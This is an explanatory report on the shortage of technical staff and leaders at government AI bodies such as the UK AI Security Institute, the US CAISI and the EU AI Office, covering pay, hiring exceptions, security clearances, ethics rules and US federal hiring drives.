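# The shortage of technical talent and leadership in government AI bodies

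## What is in short supply, and why it is hard to hire

Government AI bodies are the public institutes, agencies, offices and legislatures that test, regulate or make laws about artificial intelligence. Apart from the legislatures, most are a few years old, and all deal with a technology that a handful of private companies build and know best. Politicians of both US parties, former officials and outside researchers say these bodies have too few people who have built advanced AI systems, and even fewer who have managed such work.

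Testing institutes examine AI models for dangerous abilities, often before a company releases them. The UK government founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. The American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, started as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. Technical staff at these institutes write and run the tests, such as whether a model can find and exploit a software flaw or guide a novice through making a pathogen. They also decide whether a low score means that the model lacks the ability or that the test failed to draw it out.

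Regulators need technical people to enforce rules. Staff at the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, have to read a company's account of its own model and notice which measurements are missing. Legislatures need technical people to help draft laws and question witnesses. If a law applies only to models above some amount of training computation, someone working on it should know what a model trained with that amount can do and how easily a company could stay just under it.

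### Staff, leaders and recruiters

The word "talent" covers three different shortages. The most obvious is a shortage of technical staff, who do research, engineering or model testing themselves. CAISI has 20 to 30 full-time employees. The White House's AI Action Plan gave it fifteen tasks, from testing models for chemical and biological risks to coordinating a hackathon, on top of six that the commerce secretary had already assigned. The fifteen are listed in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a March 2026 brief by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of the first Trump administration.

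A technical leader has done such work and can also direct staff, set priorities and tell a minister what a result means. There is less evidence on this group. Some of it comes from interviews for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a study of how the US government could call up AI experts in a crisis. One interviewee said the US cyber agencies have plenty of security specialists but an acute shortage of people who also understand AI and can run a project that combines the two.

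Officials who can judge and recruit engineers and their managers are also in short supply. Federal hiring teams often know little about AI, and they rely on formal credentials in a field where some good safety researchers have only a bachelor's degree. Auditors found that the IRS, the federal tax agency, had not identified which AI skills it needed, and one of the agency's research groups reported losing 63 employees in 2025 who had worked on AI, according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent*, a report from a November 2026 conference of public administrators.

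A remedy for one shortage may not fix another. Hiring a hundred graduates on two-year terms does little for a laboratory where nobody can set the research agenda, and a celebrated director will struggle if the personnel office rejects every candidate without a doctorate.

### How large the shortage is

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, which the Institute for Law & AI has republished, is the most detailed attempt to find out where the expertise is. Its researchers interviewed current and former US officials, consulted specialists outside government and searched public records. They looked only at US citizens, because most people who help in a national security crisis would need a clearance. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy concludes that federal teams are often small and overextended, and that most of the relevant experts work elsewhere, especially in companies. Anthropic, Google and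 OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers on safety and security, while CAISI had slightly over 20 staff in total when the researchers wrote. The Department of Homeland Security hired roughly 50 people for an "AI Corps" in 2024, but a number of them soon left. But one interviewee thought the national laboratories had more expertise than outsiders realise.

The researchers call any map of experts outside government a best guess. Interviewees who work on AI security may also be inclined to think the government needs more people like them.

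No public source gives a vacancy rate for technical posts across government AI bodies, or counts the senior posts among them. Federal auditors found in 2023 that the Defense Department had serious trouble determining the state of its own AI workforce. People who speak of a shortage infer it from small headcounts, long task lists and interviews. This is decent evidence that a gap exists, but it doesn't reliably show how large it is.

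### What a senior engineer meets on the way in

The United States publishes the most detail about its own hiring, so the obstacles are easiest to follow there.

The first obstacle to hiring is pay. In 2025, the maximum salary was $195,200 on the General Schedule, which covers most federal employees, and $250,600 on the Executive Schedule, which covers a small number of mostly Senate-confirmed posts. Salvador and colleagues compare these limits with median pay above $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies. Agencies can add awards and bonuses, but the total may not exceed the Executive Schedule maximum unless the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) grants the job a special exception.

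According to MeriTalk, Jennifer Anastasoff, who runs the Tech Talent Project, told the November conference that mission and working conditions matter as well as pay. She said roughly 11,000 technologists had told her organisation they were interested in government service. But expressing interest does not commit anyone to taking a job, and the total counts research directors and junior programmers together, so it is better evidence of the supply of staff than of leaders.

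Anastasoff's test for an agency is whether it could hire an interested candidate within two months. The average federal agency takes longer. OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026) gives a time to hire of 101 days in fiscal 2024 and sets a target of 80 days for 2026 and 2027. AI companies hire faster. *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), from the Civil Service Commission, which regulates British civil service hiring, explains that the people AISI wanted were used to going from application to first day in one week. AISI found a lawful way to bypass the ordinary hiring competition.

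American agencies also have quicker hiring routes, but these bring in technical staff and advisers more readily than leaders. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency can borrow people from universities and non-profits, though not from companies, and the paperwork still typically takes three to six months. A separate authority covers experts and consultants from any employer. People on either route may lead projects but may not supervise employees, according to *Building AI Surge Capacity*, and contractors may not direct federal staff at all. Excepted appointments, which are lawful hires outside open competition, can carry fewer limits on the work, but the main federal kind pays on the General Schedule.

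Work with classified material also requires a security clearance. The *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)*, from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency group that oversees vetting, puts the average wait in late 2025 at 92 days for a Secret clearance and 205 days for Top Secret, excluding the slowest tenth of cases. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site, reports 197 and 243 days across all cases, but its figures cover defence contractors, not civil servants. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* shows that investigations for the highest-risk posts fell from 157 days to 60, while the number of pending cases rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000. GAO, Congress's auditor, has found the government's data on clearance times too unreliable for proper oversight, so all these figures are approximate.

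The Performance Accountability Council estimates from incomplete agency data that about 80 per cent of people under vetting can start work on a preliminary decision, before the final one. This may be of little help to someone hired to test models against classified threats, because some agencies restrict provisional clearances so tightly that holders can do hardly any useful work. Some agencies disregard drug use from several years ago while others show almost no tolerance, which matters when candidates come from Silicon Valley.

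Citizenship requirements rule out many candidates from the start. Only US citizens can hold a full security clearance, and most people with AI doctorates in the United States were born abroad. Salvador and colleagues describe the staff of American AI developers as mostly foreign nationals.

For those who remain, conflict-of-interest rules are probably the hardest obstacle. US criminal law bars officials from participating personally and substantially in any particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their own or a spouse's finances. AI companies pay engineers partly in shares that become theirs, or "vest", over several years, and the Office of Government Ethics treats the shares as a potential conflict from the day the company grants them. An engineer who joins CAISI to test a former employer's models can sell vested shares, but generally cannot sell unvested ones and usually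 forfeits them on leaving the company. If the company speeds up the vesting as a favour to the departing engineer, it may breach a separate ban on outside pay for government work.

Part-time status eases this problem. A "special government employee" serves at most 130 days a year and may keep drawing a company salary, although the criminal rule about one's own holdings still applies. The arrangement suits an adviser but hardly suits someone who runs a team.

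Finally, former officials may never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter, such as a particular contract or research programme, in which they took a substantial part while in office. Lawyers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology read the rule more strictly and tell staff returning from government that they cannot work on the same matter at all.

### An illustrative case

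Suppose two people apply on 4 January 2027 for jobs at a federal testing centre. One is 38 and manages a research team at an AI company. The other is finishing a master's degree. The salaries and shareholdings are invented, except for the manager's federal pay, which is the 2025 ceiling. The dates are based on the official averages and assume the agency starts the clearance on 5 March.

| | Research manager | Recent graduate |
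|---|---|---|
| Company pay per year | $700,000, of which $400,000 in vesting shares | $250,000 |
| Federal pay per year | $195,200 | $110,000 |
| Pay forgone over two years | $1,009,600 | $280,000 |
| Vested shares to sell | $1,500,000 | None |
| Start date at a company | 11 January 2027 | 11 January 2027 |
| Start date, ordinary federal hiring | 15 April 2027 | 15 April 2027 |
| Start date, if the job must wait for Top Secret clearance | 26 September 2027 | 26 September 2027 |

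The manager's loss includes $800,000 in shares that would have vested during the two years. Unlike the graduate, the manager also has another $1.5 million in shares to sell. Selling them is not itself a loss, but if the share price doubles during that time, the manager misses a further $1.5 million in gains.

The wait to start is as long for a graduate as for a manager, but it is harder on the manager. A graduate can fill the time with a summer job. A manager has to keep a team going for nearly nine months while planning to leave it, and the employer can make a counter-offer at any point. Investigators also have more employers, addresses and foreign colleagues to check in a longer career. Limits on work after government barely affect a graduate who goes on to write code, but senior people at AI companies deal with the government as part of the job, and a returning manager might have to stay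 out of those dealings. Citizenship rules exclude foreign graduates and foreign directors alike, but there are far fewer directors to choose from.

Federal policy currently leans towards early-career hires, who are easier to recruit. *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that guidance from August 2026 set a government-wide goal for at least 33 per cent of outside hires to be early in their careers. The government does need them. In 2018, its technology specialists over 60 outnumbered those under 30 by four to one. But someone has to lead the new hires, and an early-career hiring target does not bring in leaders.

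### Is talent the real constraint?

Members of both parties see a shortage of AI talent in government. *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) opposes the Trump administration's planned dismissals at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI. It draws on Lynne Parker, who worked on AI policy in the first Trump administration, and on bipartisan groups in the Senate and the House that called for recruiting more AI experts into government. Their complaint is much the same as the one in the America First Policy Institute's brief.

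The two sides disagree about the cause. Salvador and colleagues blame, among other things, diversity programmes and the legal protections that make federal employees hard to dismiss, which they think make managers wary of hiring anyone. Frazier blames job insecurity, since experts who read about plans to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST had good reason to hesitate to join. Both could be right about job security, because the protections mostly cover established staff, and an expert from industry would start on probation.

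Some argue that talent matters most, because money and legal powers are of little use without competent people to use them. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI described an "alarming talent deficit", which it considered the main obstacle to the country being ready for AI by 2025. The argument is strongest in an emergency, when an agency has days to find experts and no time to train any.

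Others think that government AI bodies need authority and political backing before they can attract people. CAISI has no founding statute and no regular appropriation. Salvador and colleagues calculate that it had received $30 million since 2024, compared with more than $330 million committed to its British counterpart. They ask Congress to give CAISI a legal mandate and $50 million to $100 million a year. The State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats also lacks a statute, and they think the resulting uncertainty probably holds back hiring there. They do not say the same of CAISI, but if it is true there, some of CAISI's talent shortage results from its lack of a statute. The EU AI Office fits this view less well, since it has legal powers and still has posts to fill.

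Testers often complain about a lack of time, computing power and access. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers said they now got days with a model before release, down from weeks. Researchers often share a single connection with a usage cap, and larger tests use more and more computing power. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, attributes these problems to companies giving access voluntarily, which means "you have to stay on their good side." Most of the people in the article work outside government, but CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements with developers, so his point applies there too. Hiring more engineers would not lengthen the testing window, although better engineers might get more out of it.

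A last group worries that someone on a short posting from an AI company, with a job to go back to, may favour that company's products or tell it what its rivals disclosed. On this view, the need for independent advice justifies the conflict-of-interest rules, and a government should not waive them to fill posts. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants many more such postings but concedes the risk, and its researchers suggest keeping experts away from certain information and decisions. A lack of expertise also carries a risk, because officials who cannot check a company's test results have to take its word for them. Frazier warns that if Congress does not replace the expertise that leaves, AI companies may gain even more influence over the direction of AI.

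## How the UK hired senior people from industry, and why the EU was slower

AISI describes itself as the world's largest team working on the risks of advanced AI. It recruited that team on salaries well below those at AI companies. The way it hires explains much of how it did this, though money and political backing also helped.

### The way around open competition

British law requires the civil service to fill posts on merit after a fair and open competition. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Civil Service Commission exempt appointments when the needs of the service justify it. The Commission's *Exceptions* lists ten categories, including secondments, highly specialist skills and temporary appointments. A department can usually make a temporary appointment on its own authority, subject to audit. It needs advance approval for any exception at or above Pay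 Band 2 of the senior civil service, roughly the rank of a director in a ministry. It also needs advance approval at any grade if the job pays at least that band's minimum, so hiring an engineer who manages nobody may require the same approval as hiring a director.

In 2024 AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), took a business case to the Civil Service Commission, arguing that AISI had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal and that the jobs needed AI skills that departments could not find elsewhere in government. The Commission worked with AISI on a pilot of what it calls "class approvals".

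Under a class approval, the Commission agrees to a type of job and a set of conditions before anyone has picked a candidate. The department can then make several appointments within those limits without asking about each one, and it reports the details afterwards. For AISI, the conditions covered the type of role and the selection method, which had to include technical and behavioural interviews. The first approvals covered only a few people. As AISI improved its reporting, the Commission expanded the pilot and let DSIT make more exceptions. The Commission publishes all exceptions at Pay Band 2 and above as a safeguard. It has since extended the method to other organisations.

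Applicants for technical jobs at the AI Security Institute (AISI) send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests and sit two to four interviews, one of them with AISI's leadership, according to its *Careers* page. All of that is hard to fit into the one week that these candidates were used to. The Commission's account of the pilot does not give AISI's actual time to hire.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists fifteen AISI appointments made this way at that grade or salary between April and October 2025, all temporary and for 24 months. Nine of the job titles suggest some responsibility for people or programmes, such as head of alignment, head of testing and software engineering manager. The other six are engineers and scientists. So AISI used one route to bring in both technical staff and technical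 leaders, which the American schemes for borrowing outside experts cannot easily do.

AISI's reliance on exceptions has two drawbacks. A two-year appointment at this level cannot be extended without fresh approval from the Commission, although a separate category lets departments make some temporary staff permanent. Exceptions also attract political suspicion. After several appointments drew public interest in the summer of 2024, the Commission reviewed the appointments by exception that departments had made on their own authority in July and August. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request lists sixteen appointments by exception in those two months, and says that many of the department's recent ones were AISI technical staff. The Commission was largely satisfied with what it found across government, but made six recommendations. When it checked over a year later, only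 about half of the organisations had fully adopted them.

Exceptions on this scale are not unusual in the civil service. The Commission considered 442 exceptions between January and November 2025, 176 of them at Pay Band 2 or above (Owen, 2025, *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends*).

### What AISI pays

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays its technical staff a civil service base salary plus a "technical talent allowance". The allowance is ordinary pay, but AISI's pension contribution of 28.97 per cent applies only to the base salary. The pay bands below come from AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert, which closed in June 2026. The last column is the pension rate multiplied by each base salary.

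| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total salary | Employer pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £37,150 | £27,850–£37,850 | £65,000–£75,000 | £10,762 |
| 4 | £44,195 | £40,805–£50,805 | £85,000–£95,000 | £12,803 |
| 5 | £58,040 | £46,960–£56,960 | £105,000–£115,000 | £16,814 |
| 6 | £71,525 | £53,475–£63,475 | £125,000–£135,000 | £20,721 |
| 7 | £71,525 | £73,475 | £145,000 | £20,721 |

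The allowance roughly doubles the base salary at most levels. The advertised job was on a team that studies whether models can recognise tests or conceal their reasoning. AISI expected to fill it at level 4, or possibly level 5 for an exceptional candidate, so a researcher with a strong record in AI safety would start on around £90,000.

That is far below industry pay. Technical workers at the top AI companies can easily earn seven figures in dollars, according to *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an autumn 2025 article in the AI policy publication Transformer. At the article's exchange rate, AISI's level 7 salary is about $196,000, almost the same as the 2025 ceiling on the main US federal pay scale. British salaries are generally lower than Californian ones, so AISI's offer is more competitive in London than the conversion suggests. Even so, higher pay can't be the main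 reason AISI outgrew its American counterpart.

Nationality rules probably matter more. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality into technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Only some of its posts require security vetting. The less intensive kinds of vetting usually require about two years of recent residence in the UK, and the most intensive kind usually requires ten. A foreign researcher whom an American agency could not clear at all may be able to start at AISI and qualify for vetting later.

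The AI Security Institute (AISI) has not solved its pay problem, however. In mid-2026 it advertised a £44,620 post to work on the technical allowance and on keeping staff. The advert, *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, calls these issues "top priorities" for the institute's director and chief technical officer.

### Who came, and how long they stayed

The AI Security Institute (AISI) told Transformer that it had around 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. By mid-2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, according to its *About* page, and a budget of £66 million a year.

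Some early recruits had managed research at the companies whose models AISI tests. Geoffrey Irving, later AISI's chief scientist, recounts in *Why I joined AISI* that he had led one team at OpenAI and another at DeepMind. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team, whose work is closer to policy than to engineering. Chris Summerfield, a research director, had led research at the University of Oxford. The chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor and entrepreneur.

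None of these people ran the institute day to day. Its founding director, Oliver Ilott, was a civil servant who had worked in the prime minister's private office and on the Covid taskforce. Adam Beaumont took over as interim director in autumn 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and had led an AI research lab, but his career was in government.

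AISI no longer has an interim director. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported in August that Henry de Zoete had taken the job and that Beaumont was returning to GCHQ. De Zoete had advised the previous government on AI and helped to set up AISI, and had earlier founded a company that helped households with their bills. Nate Burnikell, a career civil servant, became chief strategy officer. His official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, says he had previously set AISI's research strategy and led its technical research and evaluation teams.

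Britain gave the top job to people who knew how government works, rather than to industry experts, and filled the posts just below it with people who knew how AI research works. There is a good case for that arrangement, since a director has to deal with ministers and budgets as well as research. DSIT took a similar view when it advertised in 2026 for a director general for AI on up to £174,000, saying it was not looking for "the most technical person in the room" (Dunton, *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*).

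Many of the senior scientists have since left or stepped back. Irving agreed to join in December 2023 and started in April 2024. About two years later, he announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was returning to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would start a nonprofit. He called AISI his favourite job so far. Researchers from AISI's alignment team, which works on making AI systems behave as intended, joined him at the nonprofit. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) describes it as a merger of forces with Timaeus, an alignment theory start-up. The founders first named the nonprofit Sequent, then renamed it Resolution. A well-known scientist can draw other researchers into government, but some may leave when that person does.

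Leung had split her time between AISI and Downing Street since August 2025, when she became the prime minister's AI adviser. At the end of September 2026 she gave up both full-time roles because of personal circumstances. She became AISI's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI lists Yarin Gal as a former research director.

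These careers are too few to give a retention rate. Irving's two years match the standard length of the appointments on the Commission's list, so some people would probably leave after two years even if everyone enjoyed the work.

A common worry is that officials will leave for the companies they oversaw. There is little evidence on whether this happens at AISI itself. DSIT records show two senior officials moving to Anthropic in 2025, a head of AI engineering and a deputy director for international AI policy. The records do not show that either worked at AISI. None of the leavers that DSIT (2026) lists for the first quarter of 2026 went to an AI developer. But each set of records covers only a handful of people, mostly senior, and may omit research engineers who left at the end of their two-year terms.

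The restrictions on those two leavers were fairly light. The engineer joined Anthropic the day after leaving government, with a duty not to use privileged information. The policy official had to avoid dealings with the UK government for three months and could not lobby it for Anthropic's particular benefit for a year, though she could still work on the company's cooperation agreement with the government. Rules lighter than the American ones make a spell in government more attractive to people from industry, but they protect the public less if those people favour a past or future employer. Outsiders would struggle to notice such favouritism at AISI because much of its testing involves models that are not yet public.

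### Why the EU AI Office was slower

The EU AI Office recruits from the same pool under tighter rules. It opened in 2024 and had more than 125 staff by autumn 2025. Its safety unit had recruited some strong technical people, including some from Google, Oxford and AISI. But Transformer found that the office was struggling to hire and its most senior technical posts were still empty.

The EU AI Office's recent job adverts offered salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, with very little tax. András Baneth, an EU staffing consultant, blamed rigid pay scales that leave little room to attract people from the private sector. The office has no equivalent of AISI's allowance.

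The office also has to hire EU citizens. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European technology think tank, said that the pool of European AI talent is very small, and that many of the best people had moved to the United States or preferred cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. The office also faces pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities. Baneth doubted that any formal rule requires this and thought it was more likely "an implicit political desire". Balancing nationalities is a reasonable aim for an office whose decisions affect all 27 countries, but it does the most harm when few people are qualified for a post.

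Hiring at the EU's AI Office takes several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute. The institute is a nonprofit that works on risks from AI and is a donor to Transformer's publisher. At least two people left the AI Office for the UK's AISI in 2025.

The most senior posts took the longest to fill. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reports that the post of head of AI safety was vacant from the office's creation in June 2024 until December 2025. Delescluse had two decades of experience in digital policy. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the appointment only in August 2026, about twenty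 months later and the day after the office gained its enforcement powers. The office therefore prepared to enforce the law without anyone in the job. The adviser, Alessandro Abate, is an Oxford professor who studies how to verify and control systems that behave partly at random, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*, and this expertise is relevant to testing.

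The Commission maintains that the office has the people it needs to begin. In 2026, after news about Anthropic's Mythos, a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU could enforce its rules on advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, replied that the office had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that more than 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Virkkunen added that the EU's cybersecurity agency provides support. The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent scientists.

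This is a respectable team, but someone with a technical background, such as a security specialist, may never have trained or evaluated a large model. The office also fell short of its plan to have about 160 staff by the end of 2025. In August 2026 the units for AI safety and for regulation and compliance had 71 people in total, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts across the two during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that these units needed at least 200 people.

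The comparison with Britain is somewhat unfair to the EU. AISI started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million, and has no law to enforce. Its researchers can concentrate on advanced models, while the AI Office has well over 100 responsibilities and needs lawyers and administrators to meet them. AISI would therefore probably have built a technical team faster even under EU hiring rules, though their citizenship requirement would have excluded some of its candidates.

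### Did senior hiring make AISI effective?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call AISI "highly effective". They cite the dozens of vulnerabilities it has found in models before release, the spread of its testing software, Inspect, and its success in bringing technical talent into government. Hiring technical talent can help AISI do good work, but doesn't prove that it has. The figure for vulnerabilities comes from DSIT's annual report, so the government is assessing its own institute. The spread of Inspect is stronger evidence, because other countries' institutes and independent testers chose to use it.

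Experienced research managers may have contributed to all this. They know which experiments are worth running, and company safety teams may take criticism from former colleagues more seriously. But AISI had other advantages, and a comparison with CAISI shows how hard it is to separate their effects from those of its hiring.

AISI has roughly ten times as many staff as CAISI. The funding gap depends on how it is measured. The totals that Salvador and colleagues compare give a ratio of eleven to one, but the British total is money promised, while the American total is money already handed over. AISI's annual £66 million is worth about $89 million. The annual ratio is about six to one if CAISI's $30 million covers two years, and about nine to one if it covers three budget years. Estimates of six to one and eight to one can therefore both be reasonable.

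AISI has much more money and staff than CAISI, so it should find more problems whoever leads it. Counting the findings that AI companies credit to each institute in their system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models, would measure output better than headcount does. But companies decide what to mention, and the count would still favour the institute with more testers and better access. AISI also has priority access to computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion and direct access to the prime minister's office, while CAISI has repeatedly changed leaders. AISI's resources may also have attracted the senior people who get the credit for its success, since its adverts promise recruits early access to models and plenty of computing power.

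A dispute in autumn 2026 showed that even skilled staff can't test a new model if its developer withholds it. AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In September the White House asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time within a month. Access resumed after 17 days, and AISI had the same skilled staff throughout.

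Only legislation could give AISI a right of access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that in the meantime it should depend less on early testing, do more research on subjects such as verification, and help British firms that check AI systems. They also warn against spreading its technical staff too thinly. The EU AI Office has been able to demand information and access since August 2026, but it has fewer specialists than AISI to examine what it receives.

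## US federal hiring drives and the turnover at the top

The US government has twice tried to get around its slow hiring system with a "surge", the officials' term for a central campaign to recruit many specialists at once. President Biden launched the National AI Talent Surge in October 2023, and the Trump administration announced the US Tech Force in December 2025. Each brought in hundreds of people, but few of them seem to have worked on testing advanced models. CAISI, which does that testing, has repeatedly lost its directors.

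### The AI Talent Surge

Biden's executive order on AI intended the surge to help agencies use and regulate AI, and to strengthen AI research. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) describes the two faster hiring routes opened by OPM, the federal personnel office. Direct-hire authority let agencies skip the usual rating and ranking of applicants in six job categories, such as data scientist and computer engineer. Agencies could also make excepted appointments of up to four years and change the qualifications a job required. In the first months, about 30 per cent of the job announcements used direct hire.

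Applications to the government's technology recruitment programmes rose by an average of 288 per cent in the month after the order. By the end of March 2024, agencies had hired more than 150 people and the special programmes another 22. Agencies outside the Defense Department planned to hire over 500 more by September 2025 and said they needed more than 350 others beyond that. *US Tech Force*, the Institute for Law & AI's analysis of the later drive, puts the number hired in the surge's first year at around 250.

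The official count of hires covered "AI and AI-enabling" jobs, which included lawyers, economists, programme managers and recruiters as well as engineers. Senior technologists were a minority in the special programmes. The Presidential Innovation Fellows programme, whose members spend a year advising an agency, expected to take on 34 people in 2024, while the early-career US Digital Corps expected to take on 80. The White House separately told agencies to appoint chief AI officers, but these officers' main job was to guide their own agency's use of AI.

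Some recruits used AI to shorten waits at Social Security, simplify tax filing and help veterans keep track of their medical care, according to *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (Bennett, 2025). Others wrote policy on government use of AI, or worked on the electricity grid and faster permits. This work was useful, but the government learned little from it about what the newest models could do.

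### Why the newest hires went first

Several former officials told Bennett that most of the surge's recruits were out of government within months of President Trump's return in January 2025. Angelica Quirarte, who had helped to hire about 250 AI experts in less than a year, estimated that about 10 per cent of them, or around 25 people, remained that April. Her estimate is not a payroll count, and she had resigned after 23 days under the new administration.

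People hired in the surge were easy to dismiss. New federal employees typically spend their first year on probation, so most people who joined in 2024 still lacked the protections of established staff in early 2025. Excepted appointments under the surge were also temporary. When Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) set out to shrink the workforce quickly, it dismissed thousands of people on probation or fixed terms, including hundreds of recent technology hires.

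Others lost their jobs when DOGE absorbed the US Digital Service and Musk closed 18F, a technology office that had helped the tax agency build a free filing service. In February 2025, more than 20 civil servants in technical roles resigned together from DOGE, refusing to use their expertise for its programme, as Slodysko and Tau (2025) reported for the Associated Press.

The administration still wanted people with these skills. In April 2025 its budget director, Russell Vought, told agencies to recruit people with experience designing and deploying AI systems. Deirdre Mulligan, who had run the White House's national AI office under Biden, predicted that many candidates would now hesitate. Her prediction is reasonable, though she had an obvious political interest in making it.

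Observers expected the cuts to be worst at the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. In February 2025 news outlets reported that NIST, its parent agency, was about to dismiss up to 500 of its roughly 3,400 employees. Meyer (2025) wrote in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that the cuts "may prove fatal" to the institute because most of its staff were on probation. The institute survived, and in June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced its conversion into CAISI. NIST (2025) confirmed that it would stay within the agency.

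It is unclear how many people CAISI lost. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, mentions departures but gives neither their number nor their causes. CAISI still kept or replaced enough specialists to have a strong reputation in 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes its technical staff as widely thought to be among the best in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended.

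### The US Tech Force

By the end of 2025 the government had pushed out almost 20,000 technology workers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year*. That December OPM announced a plan to hire about 1,000 a year.

OPM advertises the jobs, tests the applicants and gives agencies a shared list of candidates. Each agency then chooses whom to interview, makes the appointment and pays for it from its own budget. The jobs are excepted appointments of one or two years. Most fellows are early in their careers, and many work in self-contained teams that report to the head of the agency or a deputy.

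The Tech Force places early-career recruits at GS-14, one of the highest grades on the main federal pay scale, which lets it pay them between $150,000 and $200,000. A US Digital Corps fellow in Washington starts on $86,000. A person familiar with the Tech Force told Nextgov/FCW that the applicants lack the experience usual at that grade, and wondered how their new colleagues would react. Senior recruitment is also a problem, because an agency using the same scale can offer a research director little more than it offers some recent graduates.

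Technology companies are supposed to supply the managers. OPM announced 29 partners at the launch, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI but not Anthropic, and there were about 40 by May. The companies train fellows and promise to consider them for jobs afterwards. They also nominate their own staff, who take unpaid leave or resign to join the government.

In March 2026 the Justice Department approved OPM's plan to let company managers keep their deferred pay while in government, which made some ethics experts uneasy. The plan removes one of the largest costs of leaving a company. It also means an official could run a government team while waiting for shares in an AI developer to vest. Such an official would be an awkward choice to lead tests of that developer's models.

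OPM had hoped to have Tech Force fellows at work by the end of March 2026. By May it had hired 180 to 200 people, but only 10 had started. The number at work rose to about 60 in June and "just about 500" in mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). At the same average rate, the programme would reach 1,000 in spring 2027, more than half a year late. Even so, the Tech Force has put about twice as many people to work as the AI Talent Surge hired in its first year.

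Far less is known about the managers. In May OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said that three or four were going through the paperwork to start. The November total does not separate managers from other engineers, so it's unclear whether the companies have lent many more. The published totals also don't show anyone working at CAISI. The Commerce Department takes part in the programme, but the listed projects involve deploying AI, building applications, modernising data and improving digital services. LawAI suggests adding model evaluation, partly because engineers might join to do national security work that they can rarely do outside government.

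### What LawAI expected to go wrong

LawAI supports the Tech Force but thinks that splitting the work between OPM and the agencies could cause problems. Its main evidence is the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which placed people from many disciplines in government early in their careers. OPM screened candidates and named finalists (825 for the class of 2024), and agencies decided whether to hire them. Over the ten years before the government ended the programme in 2025, on average, half the finalists got no federal job.

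Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, which seems to have discouraged some agencies from hiring. Long waits may also have led finalists to take jobs elsewhere. The Tech Force divides the work similarly. Unless Congress funds the salaries, an agency has to pay them from a budget it drew up before the programme existed. Well-known agencies can also take the best candidates from a shared list, leaving smaller ones short. LawAI proposes that OPM match candidates with agencies, much as American hospitals and new doctors rank each other before a central system assigns training places.

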